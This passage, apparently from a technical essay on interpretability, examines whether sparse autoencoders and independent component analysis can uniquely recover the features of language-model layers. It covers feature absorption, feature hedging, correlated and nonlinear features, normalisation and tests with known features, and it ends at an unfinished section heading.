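Sparse autoencoders tend to learn the rival description. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activation vectors made from four features with perpendicular directions. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features (the child) was active only when the common one (the parent) was, still on 5% of inputs, the parent's latent stopped responding whenever the child was present, and the child's latent came to represent the sum of the two directions. They call this feature absorption.

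They also prove that the sparsity penalty rewards it. Consider a range of SAEs with a parameter δ between 0 and 1. The child's latent has direction b + δa, and the parent's latent subtracts δ from its own strength whenever the child is present. Every SAE in this range reconstructs the data perfectly. With p₁₀ for the probability of the parent alone and p₁₁ for the probability of both, the average total strength of the two latents is

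p₁₀ + (2 − δ)p₁₁.

For animals and dogs this is 0.13 − 0.03δ, which falls from 0.13 without absorption to 0.10 with full absorption. This calculation assumes the direction a + b has length √2. If all directions had to have length one, the "dog" latent would need a strength of √2, and the total with full absorption would be 0.112, still lower than 0.13.

Absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy. When the parent was absent from 5% of the inputs containing the child, the parent's latent still responded to inputs with both features, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1. Varying the parent's strength had a similar effect. The parent's latent responded at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and didn't respond at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75.

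Chanin and colleagues studied features for the first letters of words in language models. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S but did not activate on "short". A latent specific to "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but it activated about five times as strongly as the first latent usually did, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They consider their count conservative because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly dominates.

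### A better description or an error?

"Animal but not dog" has some merit as a feature, because it fits the data exactly with fewer active features than "animal" would and is nearly independent of "dog". It is also less contrived than it sounds, since everyday words often work the same way. Many people would not call a square a rectangle or a thumb a finger, although strictly speaking both are. If a feature is whatever ICA or sparse coding would find with unlimited data, then an SAE that learns "animal but not dog" has learned the correct feature.

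However, the network may not compute with the features that describe its activations most compactly. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" latent from the activation vector, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell far more than when they removed any other latent. They then removed the latent's component along the "starts with S" direction and repeated the test, and the effect disappeared. So the model used the same direction for "short" as for other words that start with S. In terms of the example, the later layers used a, and the SAE had put part of a inside another latent. This detailed evidence covers only one word, but their general measure of absorption also requires the absorbing latent to have a large effect on the model's answer.

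The original description also looks better when there are many child features. With a hundred species, each with its own feature, the rival description has a hundred directions that all happen to contain a. A later layer that needed to know whether any animal was present would treat them all alike, and the rival description doesn't explain why. The original description is also more useful in practice, since anyone who relied on the rival's "animal" latent to detect animals would miss every dog.

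For these reasons absorption seems to be an error about the network, even though it is a good solution to the problem the SAE was trained to solve. But one can't detect the error from the distribution of h. If every animal in the data belongs to a species with its own feature, the distribution doesn't constrain a, the direction of "animal", at all, because one can add any vector to a and subtract it from every species' direction without changing any activation vector.

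Geometry might determine which description to use. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, cites work by Park and colleagues in which hierarchically related concepts in language models involve perpendicular directions. If a child's own direction b is always perpendicular to the parent's direction a, one could choose the description with that property, using perpendicularity instead of independence as the criterion.

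### Exclusion, topic and grammar

Some features of language also exclude each other. A sentence is rarely in both French and German, and a word has only one first letter. Two rare features that exclude each other are still nearly independent, but the uniqueness theorem requires joint independence, which a large group can violate even if every pair is nearly independent. If all 26 letters were equally common as first letters, two of these features would share only about 0.002 bits of mutual information. Yet describing all 26 separately would take about 1.4 bits more per word than describing them together, because the absence of 25 letters implies the presence of the last. Exactly one of the 26 is always active, so adding the same vector to all their directions adds a constant to h. If the layer may contain an unknown constant, the 26 directions are therefore no more determined than the direction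 of "animal".

Features that share a topic, such as "Lennon" and "Beatles", tend to occur together even when neither implies the other. Grammar can tie features even more closely. In a present-tense English sentence, "the subject is plural" and "the verb is plural" nearly always have the same value, so if a layer stored both, an observer would rarely see one without the other.

Such dependence may change the directions a network learns. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on pairs of features that always switched on together, with separately drawn strengths. With two pairs in two dimensions, the networks made the directions within each pair perpendicular. With three pairs, there wasn't enough room for that, so they placed the two directions of each pair side by side in a hexagon, which doesn't happen with six independent features. If the hexagon is regular, opposite corners lie on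 the same line, so this layer breaks the theorem's condition on directions as well as its condition that the sources be independent. Merging the two features on each line into one source doesn't restore independence, because any two of the three merged sources contain features from the same pair.

The hexagon appeared when the activity rate was below about 0.05. As the rate rose further, the networks stored only the sum of the two features for more of the pairs, and between roughly 0.25 and 0.5 they did so for all three. So whether the two features in a pair have separate directions depends on how often they are active.

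In a larger network with 20 features in 10 dimensions, divided into two groups of ten that switched on together, the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues suggest that one might be able to ignore superposition on suitable subsets of inputs. Such subsets would also help ICA, because when only one group is active, the strengths of its ten features are independent. Recovering ten features from ten dimensions is then an ordinary ICA problem. But a researcher would first have to find those inputs without knowing the features.

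*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) replaced the artificial features with real words. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The network had the same design as the toy model. Months that are close in the calendar tended to appear together. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions of the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" close to "December". None of the months' directions were perpendicular, but a linear decoder still explained 98% of the variance of the month features.

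When features are correlated, interference can help instead of causing errors. The network hardly reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but on real passages its reconstruction explained more than half of that feature's variance. In 81% of the test passages that contained the word, the other words improved its reconstruction. Much of the activity that represents "Beatles" in this network therefore comes from the words that appear with it.

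This arrangement also needs smaller weights overall. A network that stores n features by suppressing their interference needs n directions of length about one, so the squared lengths add up to about n. A network that uses correlations to project the data onto m dimensions needs a total of only m. This explains why clusters of related words were clear with 200 dimensions, weakened with 800, and came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

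Correlations this strong can change what ICA finds. If the feature strengths lay in a subspace of m or fewer dimensions, they would be weighted sums of at most m underlying variables. If those variables were independent, ICA would return them, and they might resemble topics more than words. Real text only approximates this case. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover 522 of the most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. Prieto and colleagues also acknowledge that a record of which words occur in a passage is much simpler than a language model's activations.

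### Feature hedging

Correlation causes a different problem when an SAE has fewer latents than the layer has features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one. When the rarer feature occurred only alongside the common one, in 20% of the common one's appearances, the latent's direction included both, with the rarer feature's component about a quarter as large. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging.

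The quarter follows from the reconstruction error. Let the latent's direction be at an angle θ to the parent's. The input is zero on 75% of occasions, the parent's direction on 20%, and the sum of both directions on 5%. Ignoring a small effect of the bias, the best direction for reconstruction satisfies

tan 2θ = 2(0.05)/(0.25 − 0.05) = 0.5,

which gives θ ≈ 13° and tan θ ≈ 0.24. For the animals and dogs above, the same calculation gives a direction of about a + 0.37b, which belongs to neither description.

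Correlation between features is enough to cause hedging, even without a hierarchy. When the features were positively correlated, a high sparsity penalty could prevent hedging. When they were negatively correlated, the latent picked up a negative component of the second feature, and a higher penalty made no difference. Adding a second latent eliminated hedging in both cases. In a hierarchy, though, a second latent replaces hedging with absorption, which gets worse as SAEs get wider. Changing the size of the SAE therefore reduces one error but increases the other.

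To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. They measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions and with a copy of the SAE trained for equally long without the added latents. In Gemma 2 2B, this movement was largest for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero for the widest SAE, with 65,536. In one example, they added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets. A latent's direction thus depends on which other features have their own latents.

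### Hierarchy on a larger scale

These toy examples contain only a few features with perpendicular directions. Plascencia used 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions to test when trained SAEs would recover all the directions and when they would merge some of them. The features were divided into 128 pairs, and in a varying share of the pairs, one feature was the child of the other. Levine, whose research agenda proposed the experiment, had proved that the best possible sparse code for one parent and child merges the two.

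None of the 200 SAEs recovered every direction, and none had a latent that met the strict definition of a merged pair. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common optimiser over the whole range of settings, gave the same result, although a third of them had only 128 latents and could not have recovered all 256 features. In the first 200, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the latents were active 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. For a typical feature, the closest latent had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7, far below the required 0.95.

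This doesn't show that hierarchy is harmless, because the SAEs also failed when no pair was hierarchical. In that case the features were independent and non-Gaussian, so the ICA theorem guarantees that their directions are unique. Over the full range of settings, the best average share of features recovered was 4.6% without hierarchy and 4.5% when every pair was hierarchical. Recovery was so low in both cases that the experiment could hardly detect an effect of dependence. As Plascencia notes, the experiment also changed dependence and frequency together, because a feature that became a child was active on 1 in 1,024 inputs instead of 1 in 32.

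### Weaker assumptions

Research on disentanglement ran into the same difficulty. Many of its methods required the hidden variables, each meant to match one property of the data, to be independent. Suppose the data are pictures of people. If the hidden variables are independent and the model reproduces the data exactly, they can't be height and shoe size, which are correlated. Better training can't fix this, since a perfect fit forces the model to mix the two. Träuble and colleagues made this argument in 2021, and in experiments with thousands of models they found that the models tended to mix correlated properties of images. A small number of labels was enough to separate them again.

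One remedy is to require only that every combination of values can occur, even if some are rare, like tall people with small feet. Wang and Jordan proposed this condition, called independent support, in 2021. In the linear model with strengths between 0 and 1, it determines the line along which each feature direction lies, even when n exceeds m. The outline of the activation vectors has an edge parallel to each of these lines, as the hexagon of three uniform features did. Because the outline depends only on which combinations occur, not on how often, correlations between the features don't change it.

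A strict hierarchy violates even this condition, since "dog" never occurs without "animal". The outline in that example is a triangle with corners 0, a and a + b. Its sides are parallel to a, b and a + b, which include the directions of both descriptions. Sparse data also pose a practical problem, because the corners of the outline usually correspond to inputs on which a large share of all features are fully active. In a layer with 4,096 features of which 40 are active at a time, nobody will ever see such an input.

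Another approach allows dependence within groups of features, as long as the groups are independent of each other. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) sketches a proof that such a decomposition is unique if no group can be split further into independent parts. For animals and dogs, this would identify the plane that contains a and b, but not a and b themselves. The result covers only decompositions into a basis, so it doesn't apply to superposition, but part of the difference argument behind the ICA theorem carries over to n greater than m. If a rival group's subspace shared no direction with any other group's subspace in either description, its features would have to be jointly Gaussian. A bigger problem in language is that shared topics may connect most features. There may then be only one group, and knowing its subspace wouldn't identify individual features.

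Data from several environments, such as different kinds of text, can help when two features occur together only because of a shared topic, since they may be independent within texts on that topic. The features need only be uncorrelated within each environment, provided that their variances change between environments. Each environment's covariance matrix is then a differently weighted sum of the same matrices WⱼWⱼᵀ. If the variances change in enough different ways, these covariance matrices determine every other weighted sum of the WⱼWⱼᵀ. By Wang and Seigal's result for a single Gaussian feature, almost every W with n up to m(m − 1)/2 is then unique among matrices with no more than n columns. The features may all be Gaussian, since the argument uses only covariances. But "dog" implies "animal" in every kind of text, so the two remain correlated in any environment with some dogs and some inputs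 without animals.

If a change to the input affects only feature i, the activation vector moves along Wᵢ, whether or not the features are independent. But whether a change affects only one feature depends on how the features are described. Replacing an animal that has no feature of its own with a dog changes h by b, while adding a dog to an empty scene changes it by a + b. In the original description, the replacement changes only "dog" and the addition changes two features. In the rival description, it is the other way round. Interventions on the input therefore reveal both b and a + b but don't determine which is the direction of "dog". An intervention on the activation vector, like the one for the word "short", can provide evidence because it tests which directions the later layers use.

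## Whether features add up linearly

The ICA theorem doesn't apply to a layer unless its activation vectors are sums of fixed directions, even if its features are perfectly independent. The equation h = Wx is therefore also an assumption. Researchers call it "linear", but they use that word for several different claims.

### Three meanings of "linear"

A representation can be linear in three senses, and the theorem requires all of them. First, each feature has a direction, so whatever it adds to the activation vector stays on one line through the origin. Second, a feature's strength is its length along that line, so doubling the strength doubles the contribution. Third, active features add up, so each contributes the same vector whatever else is active.

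The claim about length is the easiest to satisfy. Suppose a feature of strength x₁ ≥ 0 contributes x₁²W₁. We can redefine its strength as x₁², which is just as independent of the other features, and the equation holds again. Redefining the strength doesn't work if the contribution changes direction as the feature gets stronger.

Klindt and colleagues point out that additivity and continuity are enough for linearity. If adding two lists of strengths always adds their activation vectors, then doubling a list doubles its vector. The same holds for every fraction, and continuity extends it to all other real numbers. But this argument requires additivity to hold when adding two strengths of the same feature, as well as when combining different features. The test with the elephant and the pink ball combined only different objects. A nonlinear layer in which each feature traced its own curve, h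 = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), could pass it.

For yes-or-no features, one can always restore additivity by adding more features. Suppose two features produce the vectors a and b when active alone, c when active together, and zero when both are absent. Then

h = x₁a + x₂b + x₁x₂(c − a − b),

which is a linear representation with a third feature, "both". Elhage and colleagues make a similar remark, that one can see nonlinear representations as linear ones with more exotic features. The cost is independence, because the first two features completely determine the third.

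Networks may need features for combinations of properties. Klindt and colleagues note that adding the vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same result for a picture of a blue triangle and a red square as for one of a blue square and a red triangle. A layer that distinguishes the two pictures must contain something more than this sum, perhaps a feature for "blue triangle". The equation would still hold with that feature added, but the features would no longer meet the theorem's requirement of independence.

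### Why a network might be linear

Elhage and colleagues give three reasons to expect linear representations. First, a neuron that matches its input against a template gives a larger output for a better match, so feature strengths arise naturally. Second, if a feature has a direction, the next layer can read it with a single weighted sum. Third, what a network learns about a direction can carry over to inputs far from its training data.

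These reasons make linear representations convenient, not necessary. Elhage and colleagues also describe a nonlinear way to store two numbers x and y, both at least 0 and below 1, in a single number:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z,

where Z is a whole number and ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down. With Z = 10, the numbers 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.352. The first decimal place holds a rough value of x, and the rest holds y. For dense features, even a version with Z = 3 and steep slopes instead of jumps had a lower error than storing just one of the numbers or their average. Elhage and colleagues still doubt that networks use such schemes widely, because they are hard to learn, take many neurons, and have to be undone before most computation. They admit that the comparison with superposition in large models rests on intuition. If a network did use this scheme, ICA would miss it completely. When x and y are independent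 and uniform, t is uniform as well, so the activations look exactly like those of one uniform feature.

Klindt and colleagues rely on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues (2024) that gives conditions under which training produces a linear representation. The theorem assumes that hidden variables generate the data through an unknown nonlinear function, and that a network ending in a linear classifier learns to predict the class of each input. Under further assumptions about the classes, if training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy (the standard loss for classification), the activation vector just before the classifier is a linear function of the hidden variables.

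A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose an input with hidden variables x belongs to class c with probability proportional to exp(v_c·x), where v_c is a fixed vector for the class. The classifier assigns class c a probability proportional to exp(a_c·h), where a_c contains its weights for that class. Perfect training makes the two sets of probabilities equal, so for every pair of classes c and d,

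(a_c − a_d)·h = (v_c − v_d)·x.

These equations are linear in h. If the differences a_c − a_d span the activation space, then h is a linear function of x, no matter how nonlinear the maps from hidden variables to pixels and from pixels to h are.

However, the theorem assumes as many dimensions as hidden variables, which excludes superposition. In the simple case, the left-hand sides depend on only m numbers, so no h satisfies all the equations if the classes depend on more than m different weighted sums of the hidden variables. If the classes depend on m or fewer, h can still be linear with n greater than m, but then the labels already contain the compression that needed explaining.

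The theorem's hidden variables aren't independent either. The theorem assumes they lie on a sphere, where their squares add up to one, so if one variable is 1, all the others must be 0. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption doesn't match the sparse variables in their account.

### Days of the week in a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) challenges the claim that every feature has a single direction. The researchers grouped SAE latents with similar directions and examined each group's activity. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found groups in which the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, and others in which the months did.

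Any circle lies in a plane, and two ordinary features could span that plane. Engels and colleagues therefore call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are independent or never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude might be two independent features, while dog breeds might be features that never occur together. Real activations rarely fit these definitions exactly, so they measured how closely each group fit. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th as candidates for irreducible features.

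Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 questions such as "Four months from January is", and Mistral 7B correctly answered 125. On 49 similar questions about weekdays, the two models got 29 and 31 right. The researchers then replaced the position on the circle with that of another day or month and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. GPT-2 had the circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about as many as expected from guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

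Engels and colleagues propose a revised superposition hypothesis,

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …,

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers and each Vᵢ a matrix with one column per number. Features still add up, but a feature may have a plane or a larger subspace instead of a line.

### An angle has no preferred axes

Suppose a layer stores an angle θ, distributed uniformly around the circle, as x₁ = cos θ and x₂ = sin θ in two perpendicular directions. The two coordinates are uncorrelated because x₁, x₂ and their product, ½ sin 2θ, all average to zero. But they are dependent because x₁² + x₂² = 1, so when x₁ is 1, for example, x₂ must be 0.

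Rotating the axes by an angle φ gives the new coordinates cos(θ − φ) and sin(θ − φ). Since θ − φ is also uniform around the circle, the new pair has the same joint distribution as the old one. The activation vectors therefore give no basis for choosing one pair of axes over another.

Two Gaussian features of equal variance have the same symmetry, but their coordinates are independent, so every pair of axes gives a valid ICA model. No pair does for the circle, and using more than two features doesn't help. Suppose a finite set of independent, non-Gaussian features reproduced the circle, perhaps with Gaussian noise. Rotating the plane would rotate their directions without changing the distribution, so by the uniqueness theorem the rotated directions would have to lie on the original lines. But no finite set of lines stays the same under every rotation. A model with only Gaussian features also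 fails, because the circle isn't Gaussian.

If an ICA algorithm returned two axes anyway, those axes would depend on chance differences in the sample. At best, one can hope to identify the plane, as in the approach that treats dependent features as a group.

### A ring or seven spokes

A continuous angle has infinitely many values, but the day of the week has only seven, so seven ordinary features, one per day, could also have directions that form a circle. In Prieto and colleagues' word-occurrence network, correlations between twelve separate month features were enough to arrange their directions in a circle.

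Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, whether the model represents the days of the week as seven separate states or as a continuous ring. They fitted a closed curve through the seven days' average activation vectors and moved activations along it at a steady speed. When they did this in an early layer, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, as one would expect from seven separate states. When they did it in a late layer, the output changed smoothly. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found such smooth changes, which seemed to support a continuous ring.

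Gupta and colleagues then looked for something that the model might store between the days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that the time of day had an effect, but exact clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large movement outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activation inwards along the line of one of them, so it didn't fill the gaps either.

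Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands why some regions of activation space are less sensitive to change than others. They also note that weekdays are discrete, so other concepts, such as colours, might behave differently. But for weekdays, seven one-dimensional features now seem the better description. This description also fits the definition of reducibility, because each spoke is a line and the spokes never occur together.

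This saves the claim that each feature has a direction, but it doesn't make the days of the week suitable for ICA, because the seven features exclude each other and so are dependent. An algorithm might also fail to detect that they are discrete. If the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced, every average of a product of up to six coordinates is the same as for the full circle, because such products contain only frequencies below seven. A method that relies on skewness or kurtosis therefore can't distinguish the seven points from a circle. Months would have an additional problem, because twelve evenly spaced directions in a plane lie on only six lines, with January opposite July.

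The same experiments provide evidence that features add up. Gupta and colleagues took tens of thousands of web page excerpts that ended in a weekday, and replaced that day with each of the other six. In the weekday plane, the activations for a given day varied widely between excerpts, with a typical distance from their average of 0.65 times the radius of the ring. Subtracting each excerpt's average over the seven days reduced this to 0.23, or about an eighth of the original squared distance. Most of the effect of context was therefore a shift common to all seven days, as additivity predicts. But context also changed the size of the ring, which a sum of separate contributions from context and weekday can't explain.

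### Magnitudes and curves

Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can also depart from the usual picture. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences and found that the smallest ones stored an item's position in the size of its vector rather than in a separate direction. In a simplified version, the vectors of the first, second and third items are scaled by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. If A and B have the vectors a and b, the sequence A, B, A becomes 1.01a + 0.1b.

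The contributions still add up, and each lies on a line. But "A in first place" and "A in third place" share the same line, so ICA would merge them into one source, with the positions encoded in the decimal places of its value. Larger networks in the same study gave the positions separate directions, so the smaller networks may use this scheme because they lack space.

Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks. They found that it represents the number of characters in a line along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Different latents cover different stretches of the curve. The count is a single quantity, but the direction of its contribution to h changes as the count changes.

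An SAE can approximate a curve with many latents, and the approximation leaves an error with a pattern. Take a circle of radius one and N latents with evenly spaced directions, of which only the nearest is active. The average squared error is

½ − (N/4π) sin(2π/N),

or about 5% of the squared length for 8 latents and 1.3% for 16. The error is zero at each latent's direction and largest halfway between two of them. The number of latents reflects how accurate the approximation is, and the layer itself doesn't contain 8 or 16 separate features.

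The errors of real SAEs do have structure. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that a linear function of the activation vector predicts about half of the error vector. However, an SAE would also leave structured errors if it missed some ordinary features or systematically underestimated their strengths, so this finding is weak evidence for curves.

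### Normalisation

Most language models rescale an activation vector before the next part of the network uses it. A simple version of this normalisation divides the vector by its length, giving Wx/‖Wx‖. This divides every feature's strength xᵢ by the same number, ‖Wx‖, and leaves the feature directions unchanged.

Normalisation makes independent features dependent. Suppose two yes-or-no features have perpendicular directions of length one. After normalisation, a feature has strength 1 if it is active alone and 1/√2, or about 0.71, if both are active. A strength of 0.71 for one feature therefore implies that the other is active.

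In fact, no layer whose activation vectors all have exactly the same length can fit an ICA model with more features than dimensions. To see this, write h = x₁W₁ + r, where r contains the contributions of all the other features. Since x₁ and r are independent, each value of x₁ can occur with each value of r. If x₁ can be s or t, the two resulting vectors have equal length only if

W₁·r = −(s + t)‖W₁‖²/2.

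For a given r and s, only one t satisfies this equation, so x₁ has just two possible values. The equation also requires W₁·r to be the same for every r, which is possible only if W₁ is perpendicular to all the other directions. The same is true of every feature's direction, but m dimensions allow at most m perpendicular directions. Adding Gaussian noise wouldn't solve this problem, because it would make the lengths vary.

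In practice, the damage to linearity can be small. If 40 nearly perpendicular yes-or-no features are active on average, give or take about six, the divisor varies by only about 8%. It varies more if a few features are much stronger than the rest. In many language models, researchers can also use the activation vectors before normalisation, because the model normalises only the copy that each part reads. But each part computes its own contribution from a normalised copy, so some of the dependence may return in later layers.

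### Giving up the linear equation

If features don't add up linearly, one could let h be any smooth, invertible function of independent features. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) proved that this model always has infinitely many solutions. Hyvärinen and colleagues use a construction that Darmois published in the early 1950s to explain the problem.

Two neurons whose activations h₁ and h₂ vary continuously can be described by two new features that are independent of each other. The first is h₁ itself. The second is, for each input, the share of inputs with the same h₁ that have a smaller h₂. This share is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever h₁ is, so it is independent of h₁, and the two features together determine both activations. The same method works starting from h₂, h₁ + h₂, or almost any other function of the two.

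Suppose cat and car have independent strengths, both uniform between 0 and 1. The first new feature can be their sum, and the second can be the rank of the cat's strength among all inputs with the same sum. When the sum is at most 1, this rank is the cat's share of the sum, so strengths of 0.2 and 0.6 become a sum of 0.8 and a rank of 0.25. The two new features are independent, and together they determine cat and car. Replacing the sum with its own rank makes both new features uniform, like the old ones. Independence is therefore no longer a reason to prefer cat and car to a pair that includes cat+car.

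Without a restriction on the mixing function, one can't recover the number of features from h either. When the activations vary continuously, a version of the construction for m neurons always produces m independent features, even if the layer contains a thousand times as many. So one can't tell from h whether the layer is in superposition.

Additional information or assumptions can restore uniqueness. Hyvärinen and colleagues review methods that use changes over time or an observed label, such as where each sample came from. These methods require the features to be independent across time steps or within each group of samples, so a rival description must meet many more conditions. Other methods restrict the function. According to *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022), Gresele and colleagues excluded many of the usual counterexamples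 by requiring each feature to influence the data independently of the others. Small changes to different features must then move the data in perpendicular directions, which is impossible with more features than dimensions. The methods based on time or labels generally require an invertible function, which also excludes superposition.

A layer that is only slightly nonlinear need not lose everything. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, studied data of the form

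h = Wx + g(x),

where W is invertible and g is a small nonlinear term. They showed that one can still approximately recover W and the independent features. Invertibility again means that there are as many features as dimensions. With more features, small deviations could do more harm, because telling rival sets of directions apart may require high-order cumulants, and a slight nonlinearity could change these by more than the difference between the rivals.

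Sparsity limits the effect of interactions between features, because two features can only interfere with each other's contributions when both are active. At an activity rate of 0.01, two independent features are both active on one input in 10,000, so even a strong interaction between a particular pair would barely affect the distribution of h. A continuous circle departs from the model in a different way, because no pair of axes in its plane is closer to correct than any other. A smaller circle would affect h less, but it would have the same problem.

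## What trained sparse autoencoders show

Independence and linearity are conditions on the layer. Researchers look for a layer's features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and different SAEs often return different directions for the same layer. This may be because the layer has no unique set of feature directions, because training fails to find a unique set that does exist, or because the SAEs have too few or too many latents.

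### Why an SAE is not an ICA method

An ICA method looks for directions whose strengths are independent of each other. The training objective of an SAE has no term for independence. It is typically the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the total strength of the latents, as in sparse coding, where λ sets how heavily activity is penalized. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input.

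The sparsity penalty distorts the strengths even when the directions are right. Suppose h = xW₁, where W₁ has length one and the SAE has a latent with this direction. The objective is smallest when the latent's strength is x − λ/2, so the SAE underestimates the feature, and the latent is zero when x is below λ/2. But with no limit on activity, the objective would not favor the true directions, because two latents per neuron, pointing both ways along its axis, can reconstruct every activation vector exactly.

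In the encoder of a standard SAE, each latent only computes one weighted sum of the neurons and applies a threshold or a TopK selection, whereas finding the sparsest explanation of h requires comparing combinations of features. Under the ICA theorem, the distribution of h determines the number of features, but the user of an SAE chooses the number of latents before training.

### Tests with known features

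*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an SAE with no biases and no penalty on activity, whose encoder and decoder share the same directions. If these are the features' true directions, the SAE estimates the strengths x as ReLU(WᵀWx), and negative overlaps between features make the estimates too small. For three features at 120° to each other with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the estimates are 0.3, 0 and 0. Cui and colleagues call these errors feature shrinking and feature vanishing.

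The SAE causes only part of the loss, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation vector. Its encoder causes the further drop from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.

Cui and colleagues prove that the errors disappear when features are so rare that two are almost never active at once. They also prove that the true directions are then the only optimum for an SAE with exactly n latents. Their proof assumes that no two directions have a positive overlap. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can meet this condition, so the proof covers at most 2m features. With 2m latents or more, the solution with two latents per neuron also reconstructs everything, so uniqueness can fail. In their test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, each latent responded to fewer features as the features became rarer. This agrees with the theory, although the proof does not cover that many features.

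In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger guarantee for a different training method. They assume that each activation vector combines a limited number of features with non-negative strengths. The same data can have several such descriptions, so they first define when features are identifiable, using sparse coding rather than independence. Their algorithm adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent is active occasionally but rarely. They prove that a basic version of the algorithm recovers all the features if the data follow their model and meet certain conditions. They then tested an extension, called Group Bias Adaptation, empirically on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B.

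Nelson and colleagues measured how much of the problem comes from the encoder. They generated activation vectors from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 features active at a time and both positive and negative strengths. They trained several SAEs on these vectors and matched the directions between each pair of SAEs. The average absolute cosine similarity was only 0.61 for standard TopK SAEs, which could not fit the data properly because they don't allow negative strengths. Allowing negative strengths raised the similarity to 0.94.

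Even then, two SAEs agreed on only about 26 of the 40 active latents for a typical input. When the researchers kept the learned directions but replaced the encoder with a step-by-step sparse coding algorithm, agreement rose to about 38. SAEs trained with a five-step encoder and a penalty on overlap between latents active together agreed almost perfectly on both the directions and the active latents. For these data, then, a basis existed, and SAEs missed it in large part because of the standard encoder.

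The encoder may also explain why none of Plascencia's SAEs recovered all 256 features in 64 dimensions, even when the features were independent. Doubling the training time in one setting raised the typical similarity to the true directions only from 0.727 to 0.729.

These data are hard for a standard encoder, as a rough calculation shows. When the features are independent, about eight are active at a time, with strengths between 1 and 2, and the interference along the direction of an inactive feature has a standard deviation of about 0.54. An encoder that projected h onto the true directions and applied a threshold of 1 would therefore report about eight inactive features as active, which is as many as are really active. In Nelson and colleagues' data, the weakest active features are about four times as strong as the interference, compared with about twice here. Plascencia leaves open whether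 the encoder, the optimisation or the data caused the failure. The final losses of runs with different random starts agreed to three decimal places, so equal losses are poor evidence that training has found the right directions.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested the effect of dictionary size by training TopK SAEs on data with a known number of features. They matched directions one to one and averaged the absolute cosine similarities.

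| Latents | True features | Similarity to true directions | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | About 0.97 |
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many latents as features, the SAEs found nearly all the true directions but agreed less with each other. The comparison with the true features uses only the best 80 latents, while the comparison between runs also includes the 80 surplus latents, which can differ from run to run. Two SAEs can therefore have low agreement even if a unique basis exists and both have found it.

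In the test with 16 features, an SAE with a penalty on activity scored 0.63, which may be no better than chance. In the data's eight dimensions, a random direction has an average similarity of about 0.68 to the closest of 16 others, although one-to-one matching lowers this somewhat. Song and colleagues explain the success of the TopK SAE with a uniqueness theorem for sparse codes, but the version they cite would need 940,800 activation vectors in this case, and they used 50,000. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which SAEs trained on language models don't achieve.

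### Larger dictionaries

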